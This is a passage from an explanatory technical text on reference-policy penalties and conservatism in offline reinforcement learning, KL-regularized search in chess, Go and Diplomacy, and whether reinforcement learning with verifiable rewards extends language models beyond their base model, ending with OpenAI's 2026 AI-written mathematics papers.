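Ni and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots in a program called NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian". It trains 100 world models on the dataset. To generate practice for the agent, it picks one of the models at random and simulates what happens after a recorded history. It keeps the same model for the whole simulated run, so the agent can work out from experience which kind of world it is in. The agent's network has a memory that can span a full episode of 1,000 steps.

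NEUBAY uses the disagreement between its models' predictions only to decide when to stop a simulation, and doesn't lower the reward when the predictions are uncertain. By default, a simulation ends when the disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. The agent can therefore practice actions that are missing from the data, as long as the disagreement stays within that limit.

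Most methods of this kind simulate only 1 to 20 steps, because small prediction errors accumulate. In most of NEUBAY's tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the simulated runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. *Layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside each world model, helps make these longer runs possible. It limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions without it began to diverge after about ten steps.

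Long simulations reduce overestimation by giving less weight to bootstrapped values. After H simulated steps, the training target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q,

where Q is the bootstrapped value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in Q adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 8 after 256.

The effect over many rounds of training is larger. In the recursion described earlier, a new error of at most δ per round could accumulate to 100δ. With H-step targets, the total becomes δ/(1−γ^H), which is about 20δ for 5 steps and 2δ for 64. These totals leave out errors in the predicted rewards, and because of those errors NEUBAY has to stop a simulation when the models disagree.

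### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with earlier methods on four groups of tasks. The NeoRL benchmark's movement data comes from less random policies than D4RL's. Adroit tasks involve handling objects, such as a pen or a hammer. The right-hand column gives the average of the strongest competitor in each group (for Adroit and AntMaze, the strongest that uses a world model).

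| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY has the lower average in every group, but it set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behavior and 5 of 7 with mediocre behavior and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage.

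The result on low-quality data fits the slot-machine example, since poor data is most likely to lack the best actions. On Walker2d data from random behavior, NEUBAY scored 34.1, against a previous best of 27.9. The example explains the results on narrow datasets less well. A planner with narrow data could gain the most from trying actions outside it, but its world models also have the least evidence about what those actions would do. On the medium Hopper data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8.

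Comparing versions of NEUBAY is more informative, because only one part changes at a time. The next table shows average scores after each of three separate changes, which are adding an uncertainty penalty, stopping the simulations earlier (once disagreement reaches a level that 10% of the recorded steps exceed), and removing the agent's memory. The table leaves out the five Adroit and AntMaze datasets where the score was zero.

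| Tasks | As designed | Small penalty | Large penalty | Earlier stop | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 80.1 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 22.5 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL movement | 64.7 | 61.5 | 42.5 | 16.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 1.9 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 32.7 | 1.3 |

Stopping earlier hurt performance most outside AntMaze. On 16 datasets, scores fell almost to zero and the estimated values were far above the actual returns. This supports the bootstrapping explanation.

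A large penalty also lowered the averages considerably, which is fairly direct evidence that conservatism can reduce performance. But the averages obscure large differences between datasets. A well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium Hopper data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random Hopper data, and the best weight was different for each dataset. The researchers had also tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which gave it an advantage.

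The results in the last column cast doubt on how far the slot-machine explanation applies. If the gains came from experimenting after training, removing the memory should have hurt performance a lot. It did in AntMaze, but on the movement tasks the average fell by only 4 points in D4RL and rose by 2 in NeoRL. NEUBAY's success on the movement tasks probably comes more from practicing in long simulations than from testing unfamiliar actions on the real task.

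Long simulations can also work with an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates whole episodes, penalizes uncertainty and gets strong results. They also chose NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment, as their competitors did, and anyone who can do that can also collect new data.

### Data with fewer gaps

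Another way to avoid this drawback is to start from data that contains more actions. Ni and colleagues cite several experiments in which ordinary algorithms learned well from fixed datasets without any constraint. In a 2020 study by Agarwal and others, such algorithms trained on 50 million steps recorded during an Atari-playing agent's training and outperformed that agent. MuZero Unplugged, a 2021 system that plans with a learned model, did well on a collection that included 200 million Atari steps.

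In the 2022 ExORL study, Yarats and others collected data with agents that explored without being given a task. On these varied datasets, standard unconstrained algorithms could do better than conservative ones. Exploratory data helps the unconstrained algorithms because it also records the results of bad actions. Conservative algorithms are still penalized for departing from the recorded behavior, even though that behavior was not meant to solve the task.

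These results don't contradict the failures of DDPG on fixed data, where the second agent had at most a million steps to learn from. They do show that the best strength for a bound depends on the dataset. A 2024 study by Zhai and others, which Ni and colleagues also cite, turned a pessimistic method into an optimistic one. It then did well on random HalfCheetah data but worse on other D4RL tasks. (Wider coverage has its own drawback, since it weakens the protection against wrong rewards that Li and colleagues found.)

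### When a failed trial is costly

The agent with the slot machines can reasonably make ten test plays because a losing play costs at most one payout. The decision changes if the first play on the second machine may end the run, with probability q. If the run continues, testing brings an expected 60 payouts over 100 plays, against 50 without testing, so it is still worthwhile if q is below about 17%. If ending the run also does damage worth 1,000 payouts, q must be below 1%. The dataset contains no plays on the second machine, so the agent cannot estimate q from it. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

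Tumay and colleagues study a case of this kind, in which a program must lower the level of a mechanical heart pump step by step while keeping the patient stable. The patients are in cardiogenic shock, meaning their hearts pump too little blood. Most recorded patients received enough support, so there are few records of patients who were unstable at a low pump level. A program can't turn the pump down on a real patient just to collect that data.

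Their method, GORMPO, practices in a learned world model and lowers the predicted reward when a step looks unlike the data. If p is the estimated density of the action and the resulting state, the reduction is

λ · tanh(max(τ − ln p, 0)),

where τ is a threshold and λ the largest possible reduction. Once ln p is 3 below the threshold, the reduction has reached 99.5% of λ, and stranger steps cost hardly any more. The planner can therefore still choose an unfamiliar step if its predicted reward is high enough.

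The researchers first tested this on D4RL datasets from which they had removed 22% to 27.5% of the steps, all from a region they designated as unsafe. They added the density penalty to MOBILE, a method that already penalizes disagreement between models. On Hopper, the average score rose from 95.2 to about 113 with three of the five density estimators and hardly changed with the other two. Each method had only three training runs, and MOBILE's own scores varied widely.

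The estimator that best recognized unfamiliar Hopper steps was one of the two that brought no gain. A diffusion model that recognized them poorly did bring a gain, perhaps because it gave nearly every simulated step the full penalty. The actions missing from the data in this test were mostly bad, so the test could show the benefit of avoiding missing actions but hardly the loss. Measuring the loss would require removing the best actions instead.

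The heart pump results give some idea of this tradeoff. GMB-TRPO, a rival method that keeps the policy within the data's support, kept the simulated patients most stable but largely failed to lower the pump level. Another, CORMPO, changed the level least and made little progress in lowering it. A version of GORMPO made the most progress, but no method was best on every measure.

All of these evaluations covered six-hour periods in a simulator. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about safety for real patients. The simulator uses a neural network to predict how each patient responds. If the network learned from similar records, its forecasts are least reliable at the low pump levels the policy is supposed to reach.

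## Search with and without a human anchor in games

Unlike the heart pump simulator, chess and Go have rules that determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won, so researchers can measure what a planner gains or loses by staying close to human play. The reference policy is usually a network trained to predict human moves, which game researchers call an *anchor*.

### One constant in tree search

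*Monte Carlo tree search* is the planning method behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and behind its successors. The program explores one line of play at a time, starting from the current position. At each position along the line, it follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · β(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, N is the total for all moves, and Q(a) is the average value of the positions to which the move has led. When the line reaches a new position, a value network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the averages along the line. After a fixed number of lines, it typically plays the move it has tried most often.

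The designers of AlphaGo worked out this rule by hand. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) show that it approximates planning with a KL penalty. Let π(a) be the share of tries that went to move a, counting one extra try for every move, and let |A| be the number of legal moves. If we set

α = c√N / (N + |A|),

the rule is to follow the move with the highest Q(a) + αβ(a)/π(a). Each try raises that move's π(a) and so lowers its bonus, which pushes the sums for all moves toward a common level m. When they are equal, π(a) = αβ(a)/(m − Q(a)). This is the policy that maximizes

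E[Q(a)] − α KL(β||π),

because αβ(a)/π(a) is the rate at which the penalty falls as π(a) rises.

The constant c therefore sets how far the search can move from the anchor. The search reproduces the anchor's probabilities when c is very large and relies only on the estimated values when c is near zero. Longer searches also weaken the penalty. With c = 2 and 30 legal moves, α falls from 0.18 after 50 lines to 0.05 after 1,600.

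The divergence is KL(β||π), the opposite direction from the penalty in most offline planners, so the penalty for adding a rare move is small. For a position with only two moves, one usual and one rare, the table shows how much more valuable the rare move must be before the best policy under each penalty plays it half the time.

| Anchor's probability for the rare move | Tree search, KL(β\|\|π) | Usual penalty, KL(π\|\|β) |
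|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6α | 2.2α |
| 1% | 2.0α | 4.6α |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0α | 9.2α |
| 1 in a million | 2.0α | 13.8α |

In theory, then, rarity is hardly an obstacle in tree search, but in practice the program must first try the move. If untried moves start with the same value as the usual one, the program first tries a move of probability p after about 1/p lines, so it needs about 10,000 lines to try a one-in-10,000 move once. A short search therefore works like a support constraint, as a small number of candidates does in BCQ. Grill and colleagues point out the same difficulty. They also built a version of the search that uses the exact solution instead of the visit counts. It beat the original on Atari games and simulated movement tasks, with the largest advantage when searches were short.

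### Closer to people than the imitator

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) adjusted c to make a program play well and still play like a person. For chess, they used three existing networks called Maia, each trained on about 10 million online games to imitate players of a certain rating. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. They added a search of 50 lines per move and measured how often the program's first choice matched the human player's move.

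| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 points. Search with a moderate anchor predicted people's moves better than the network trained to imitate them, but search with a weak anchor did worse than the network. The best value of c was lower for stronger chess players, which fits the idea that they calculate further ahead and care about smaller advantages.

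So a planner can become more like the people its reference policy imitates by moving away from that policy. Jacob and colleagues found this for whole distributions of moves too, after a correction based on Grill and colleagues' formula. They measured cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence between human play and the program's play (in the direction that imitation training uses) plus a constant. Maia's errors here are the reverse of those that worried Cohen and colleagues. Maia omits some of the planning that people do, and a search with a reliable value estimate restores it.

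Search also made the programs much stronger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the network alone and the network with search. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of the games and still predicted human moves better than the network alone. Both sides drew their moves at random from their policies, so the search may have won many games by avoiding the network's occasional blunders. The Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. The researchers expect that a well-tuned search would close this gap, but they did not test it against people.

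These results cover only small departures from human play. A search of 50 lines rarely reaches moves to which the network assigns very low probability, and the researchers were looking for the most human-like settings, not the strongest.

### Anchoring seven players at once

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and they need each other's help to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Ordinary tree search fails because all players reveal their orders at the same time, so the value of an action depends on what the others are choosing.

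Jacob and colleagues developed a method called *piKL* for such games. The program simulates many rounds of the current turn. In each round, every simulated player chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp{[Q(a) + α ln β(a)] / (κ + α)},

where Q(a) is the action's average payoff against the others' earlier choices, and κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Without κ, this is the familiar β exp(Q/α). The penalty is now KL(π||β), and each player's Q depends on the policies of the other six.

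The program considers at most 30 actions per player, all sampled from a network trained on human games, so it is under a rough support constraint even without a penalty (α = 0). This constraint was not enough to make it play like a person, as the unpenalized versions scored well but predicted human moves poorly.

With α = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network, and its score against six copies of that network was 1.4 times the score of a seventh copy. With a smaller penalty (α = 0.001), it beat the unpenalized versions by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. The advantage in score was less certain in a mixed group of eight programs, where the same version averaged 32.9% and its closest unpenalized rival 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

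In offline learning, the penalty keeps the planner away from actions with unreliable estimates. In Diplomacy, it helps in a different way because it also applies to the other simulated players. A plan that relies on a neighbor's support is worth little if the neighbor would never think of giving it. Without the penalty, a simulation can overrate such a plan because every simulated player follows the planner's own unusual strategy.

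### A tournament with people

Using a single α means modeling all players alike, although some people stick to common moves and others calculate carefully. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *DiL-piKL*, in which each simulated player draws a new α in every round, with 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 equally likely. The program then chooses its own action with α = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses larger values to vary its openings.

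A player who always takes an action that the anchor takes once in 10,000 times incurs a penalty of α ln 10,000, or 9.2α. The score for a whole game lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92, nearly the full score for a complete victory. At α = 0.0001, it is less than a thousandth of a point. The program expects many of the other players to play like people, but it can depart from human play with almost no penalty.

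Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search during self-play, in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself. They called the resulting agent Diplodocus and trained two versions. During training, the simulated players in Diplodocus-Low drew α from 0.0001 and 0.1, and those in Diplodocus-High from 0.01 and 0.1. They compared these versions with two other agents. DORA started from random networks and learned from self-play alone, with no penalty. BRBot learned to play as well as possible against six players that follow the human imitation network.

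The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The table ranks by Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength, the 43 participants (people and agents) who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
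| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that, with errors this large, the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. In games among programs, where the errors were about one point, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

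DORA's method had already reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data, so DORA is not simply a weak learner. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average against *any* opponent. No such guarantee exists when players need to cooperate, because there may be many workable conventions and people use only some of them. For example, two cars can pass each other safely if both keep left or both keep right. A program that practices with copies of itself may learn to keep left, which is safe among the copies but causes crashes in a country that drives on the right.

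Starting from human play does not solve this by itself. Another agent, DNVI, started self-play from networks trained on human games but had no penalty afterwards. It drifted away from human play as training continued, and it scored 15% among the programs. Diplodocus-High's prediction accuracy stayed high throughout training while its score rose.

BRBot has the opposite fault. It learned to exploit an imitation network that blunders more often than people do, so it can rely on mistakes that real opponents won't make. Diplodocus simulates people who sometimes play common moves and sometimes calculate, so its simulated opponents are harder to exploit. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

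### Move 37

The evidence from Go points the other way. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 (counting both players' moves) surprised the commentators and helped the program win. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* gives the chance of anyone playing the move as 1 in 10,000. In material published by the Barbican Centre for a 2019 exhibition, the professional player Fan Hui explains that this number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It is therefore a network's prediction of human play, not a count of how often people have played such a move.

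A planner that is certain to play a one-in-10,000 move has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from its anchor in that position. If the anchor's probability is right, this is the divergence for move 37. It is the same for any blunder with that probability, and a Go position can have many unlikely blunders. If 300 of the legal moves equally share a total probability of 1%, each is a one-in-30,000 move with a divergence of 10.3 nats, and most of them are terrible. A penalty based on this divergence therefore can't be used to tell a brilliant move from the others. AlphaGo could tell them apart because it searched the positions that would follow.

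Human play influenced AlphaGo too, because its policy network first learned from expert games and its search used this network to concentrate on likely moves. The search was of the type that Grill and colleagues analyzed, so some kind of human-trained anchor was present when AlphaGo chose move 37. The anchor was weak enough, and the search long enough, for the estimated values to outweigh it.

People also play such moves, as Lee Sedol did with move 78 in the fourth game. It helped him win, and Google DeepMind gives it the same probability, 1 in 10,000. A strict ban on moves that rare would have excluded AlphaGo's move and also one of the most admired human moves of the match.

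### Go without human games

In 2017, DeepMind removed the human games from training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the result, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It searched 1,600 lines for each move, then trained its network to match the search's choices and predict the winner.

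This search still has a prior and therefore a KL penalty. But the prior is the program's own latest network, so it changes as the program improves. The program also adds random noise to the prior at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. In a position with 300 legal moves, the noise contributes an average of 1 in 1,200 to each move's probability. This lets the program try moves that its network would almost never suggest, and the search can still reject the bad ones.

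After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games.

In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match against Master supports this only in part, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions. A more controlled test compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network predicted professional moves better and played better at first, but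 AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Neither test included a lasting penalty for departing from human play, so they don't show how much such a penalty would have weakened the program.

AlphaGo Zero's training games show that its best play was partly new. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. Around the 47th hour of training, it favored one of these, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. A planner tied closely to professional play could have learned the standard sequence, but would have been penalized for every departure from it.

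### What Go has that other tasks lack

AlphaGo Zero could do without human data because it had a better way to check its moves. Silver and colleagues gave it the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. Its learned value network could be wrong, but self-play let it correct errors by trial, which an offline planner cannot do. Mistakes in its 4.9 million training games used up only computing time.

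Departing from human play was safe in Go because the rules were known exactly, a win was exactly what the designers wanted, and a bad move could not injure anyone. A planner with a learned world model has no exact rules, so a longer search may only find more of the model's errors. The reward may also be wrong, and in the heart pump example, trying an unusual setting could injure the patient.

Diplomacy has exact rules and harmless failures too, yet DORA did poorly against people. The simulator could compute the result of any set of orders, but not which orders six human opponents would choose. Bakhtin and colleagues needed human data for that, though their program used it mainly to predict the other players and only lightly to restrict its own moves.

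## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their base model

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a similar check for language models. A program tests each answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model starts from human text. It then learns from answers it generates itself, often with a KL penalty for moving away from the model it started from. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

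### When a possible answer is out of reach

An exact support constraint rules out nothing here, because a language model assigns a positive probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every finite text. But a model that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular 1,000-token proof with probability 10^−5,000, which is so low that the proof would never appear in practice.

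In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which questions a model answers correctly within a fixed number of attempts. (This is Fang Wu, not the Yifan Wu who led the 2019 study of BRAC.) The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row may still be able to answer it, but we can be 95% confident that its chance of doing so is below about one in 2,700 per attempt.

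### Gained and lost questions

The dispute began with a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave the trained model and its base model equal numbers of attempts. The performance gap often shrank as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that training had mostly made the search for answers more efficient.

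In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the opposite after training for much longer, keeping a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference policy. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL found solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, and it gained most where the base model had struggled.

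Fang Wu's group, which includes four of the ProRL researchers, tested two ProRL models and several others. It calls a question *preserved* if both the trained model and its starting model solve it at least once, *gained* if only the trained model does, *lost* if only the starting model does, and *out of support* if neither does. The group calls changes in the number of questions in each category *empirical support dynamics*.

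| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

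The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question on science, factual knowledge, logic or programming. OLMo-2 had only 256. Every model lost more questions than it gained.

Some of this could be chance, since a question that a model gets right once in several thousand attempts may be solved in one test and not in the next. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur about one time in three, and one like OLMo-2's about one time in seven. Chance can't plausibly explain ProRL-1.5B-v2's split of 48 to 175.

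ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all started from models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model itself trained with reinforcement learning. For these three, the table therefore shows what a further round of training adds, not the full difference from a model trained only to predict text.

### Better on the first attempt

The counts leave out large gains in reliability. Wu and colleagues also used puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. In graph coloring, the model has to color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. In leg counting, it adds up the legs of the animals in a list. The table shows the share of puzzles solved within a given number of attempts.

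| Puzzle | Model | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, hard set | Starting model | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| | ProRL | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | Starting model | 0% | 19% | 41% |
| | ProRL | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | Starting model | 4% | 28% | 40% |
| | ProRL | 28% | 30% | 30% |

On the hard coloring set, the starting model also reached 100% at 2,048 attempts, so all these puzzles count as preserved. But its success rate, which averaged 12%, varied widely between puzzles. If the rate had been 12% on every puzzle, the model would have solved practically all of them within 64 attempts, but it solved only 82%. It must have solved a few of the puzzles only about once in a thousand attempts.

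Wu and colleagues list the 20-point puzzles as a case of expansion because ProRL was still ahead at 4,096 attempts, the largest number they tried. By then the starting model had reached 90%, which is about what ProRL achieves in a single attempt. Anyone who has to pay for the attempts, or has no program to pick out the correct answer, would reasonably call ProRL's single-attempt success a new ability.

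One explanation the researchers suggest is that training makes each part of a solution more reliable. Suppose coloring 20 points takes 20 correct choices. A model that makes each choice correctly 70% of the time completes the puzzle 0.08% of the time, while a model that is correct 99% of the time per choice completes it 82% of the time. Much like stitching, this combines steps the starting model usually gets right into a complete solution it almost never writes.

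Better formatting may also explain some of the reported expansion. The starting model often wrote its answers in a form that the checking program rejected, while ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and had learned the expected form. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and accepted more formats to make the comparison fairer, but ProRL's published scores came from a stricter test.

### Lucky guesses

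Large numbers of attempts create the opposite problem. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 8,192 times would have a 99.97% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. The starting model doesn't guess at random, but it may have "solved" some questions only because its guesses varied enough to include the right answer. Training would then "lose" such a question by making the model stick to one wrong answer.

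Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks often cover only the final answer. Their figures are compatible with this reading, because ProRL's final answers became much more concentrated. The average entropy of the answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, where zero means that a model always gives the same answer. Tu and colleagues also report that gains from RLVR are often larger on measures that require valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

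Programming problems give better evidence, since a random guess rarely passes a set of tests. On the study's three sets of programming problems, the first ProRL model gained 16 problems and lost 37, so lucky guesses can't explain all of its losses. But AceReason 7B gained 7 and lost 9, so the evidence for serious losses is stronger for the small ProRL models than for the larger models.

Tu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, raise further doubts about the gains, because in many reports the trained model gets more attempts than the base model or the test problems may have appeared in the training data. When they reran two published models under standard conditions, the scores on the 2024 AIME differed from the reported ones by 7.9 and 6.1 points, or about two of the contest's 30 problems in each case. They still consider RLVR effective, but treat claims of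 better reasoning as provisional until researchers compare the models under matched conditions.

### The penalty or the samples

The KL penalty could hold a model near its starting point, but so could the practice of learning only from its own answers. The exact solution of the penalized problem helps to separate them. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula β exp(Q/α) multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability

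p · e^(1/α) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/α)).

This is never lower than p. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k therefore can't fall for any k. An ideally enforced KL penalty thus never causes a lost question, but it can limit gains if α is large.

Learning from samples has a different limit. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO, the most common algorithm for RLVR, scores each answer relative to the others in its batch. If all the answers to a question are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The table assumes batches of 16 answers.

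| Starting chance of a correct answer | Chance that 16 answers include one | Best policy, α = 0.2 | Best policy, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 87% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 1.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.015% | 99.8% |

With the weaker penalty, the best policy solves even the one-in-a-million question almost every time. But the program would have to return to the question about 62,500 times, on average, before it generated one correct answer to learn from. Removing the penalty changes nothing in this range. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards are especially sparse when a domain or style of reasoning is new to the model, which is where going beyond the base model would matter most.

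Learning from samples can also discard solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 10% of the time and by method B 1% of the time. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm strengthens each method in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Under its average update, with all wrong answers counted as one option, B rises to about 1.8%, then falls to about 0.32% by the time A reaches 99%. The KL-penalized optimum would keep the ratio of A to B at ten to one, with about 90% for A and 9% for B. Losing B does no harm on this problem, but B may be the only method that works on another.

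So a KL penalty can help *keep* rare solutions, which is part of why ProRL has one. Another remedy is to reward rare successes more. Tu and colleagues summarize work by He and colleagues (2025), which found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already likely. An extra reward for unlikely correct proofs improved theorem proving when the model had many attempts.

### Training without the penalty

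DAPO, a 2025 recipe by Yu and colleagues, drops the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions from an outside source. Both runs used the same problems, from DeepMath-103K. The next table shows the two benchmarks with the most changes, at 256 attempts per question.

| Benchmark | Training | Correct on first attempt | Gained | Lost |
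|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Supervised | 36.0% | 28 | 18 |
| Minerva | DAPO | 40.8% | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | Supervised | not reported | 49 | 25 |
| OlympiadBench | DAPO | not reported | 25 | 61 |

DAPO reduced the total number of solved questions on four of six benchmarks, while supervised training reduced it on none. If the DAPO runs followed the published recipe, these losses occurred without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training on outside solutions also let the model solve more new questions than training on its own samples did, which agrees with the calculation above.

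A longer DAPO run started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL, and the model lost more questions as training went on. On OlympiadBench, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps. ProRL-1.5B-v1, which was trained with a penalty, gained 3 and lost 26 on the same benchmark. This would fit the idea that the penalty protects rare solutions, but ProRL had 8,192 attempts per question while DAPO had 256, and the two runs also differed in training data and length.

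A penalty that is too heavy holds a model back, as in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. But Wu and colleagues compare whole recipes, and they acknowledge that identifying the component responsible would require experiments that change one thing at a time. The evidence so far points more to the samples than to the penalty.

### New theorems

The strongest evidence that a language model can go beyond what people have written comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Experts had been unable to solve many of the problems for decades.

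Later that month OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. This resembles move 37, because a model that only repeated what experts believe would have tried to prove the hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that two of the three specialists checking the disproof, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.

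Mathematicians have verified only part of this work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems that came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By late November, about 42% of the main results had such code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers after experts found a significant error, and had corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable.

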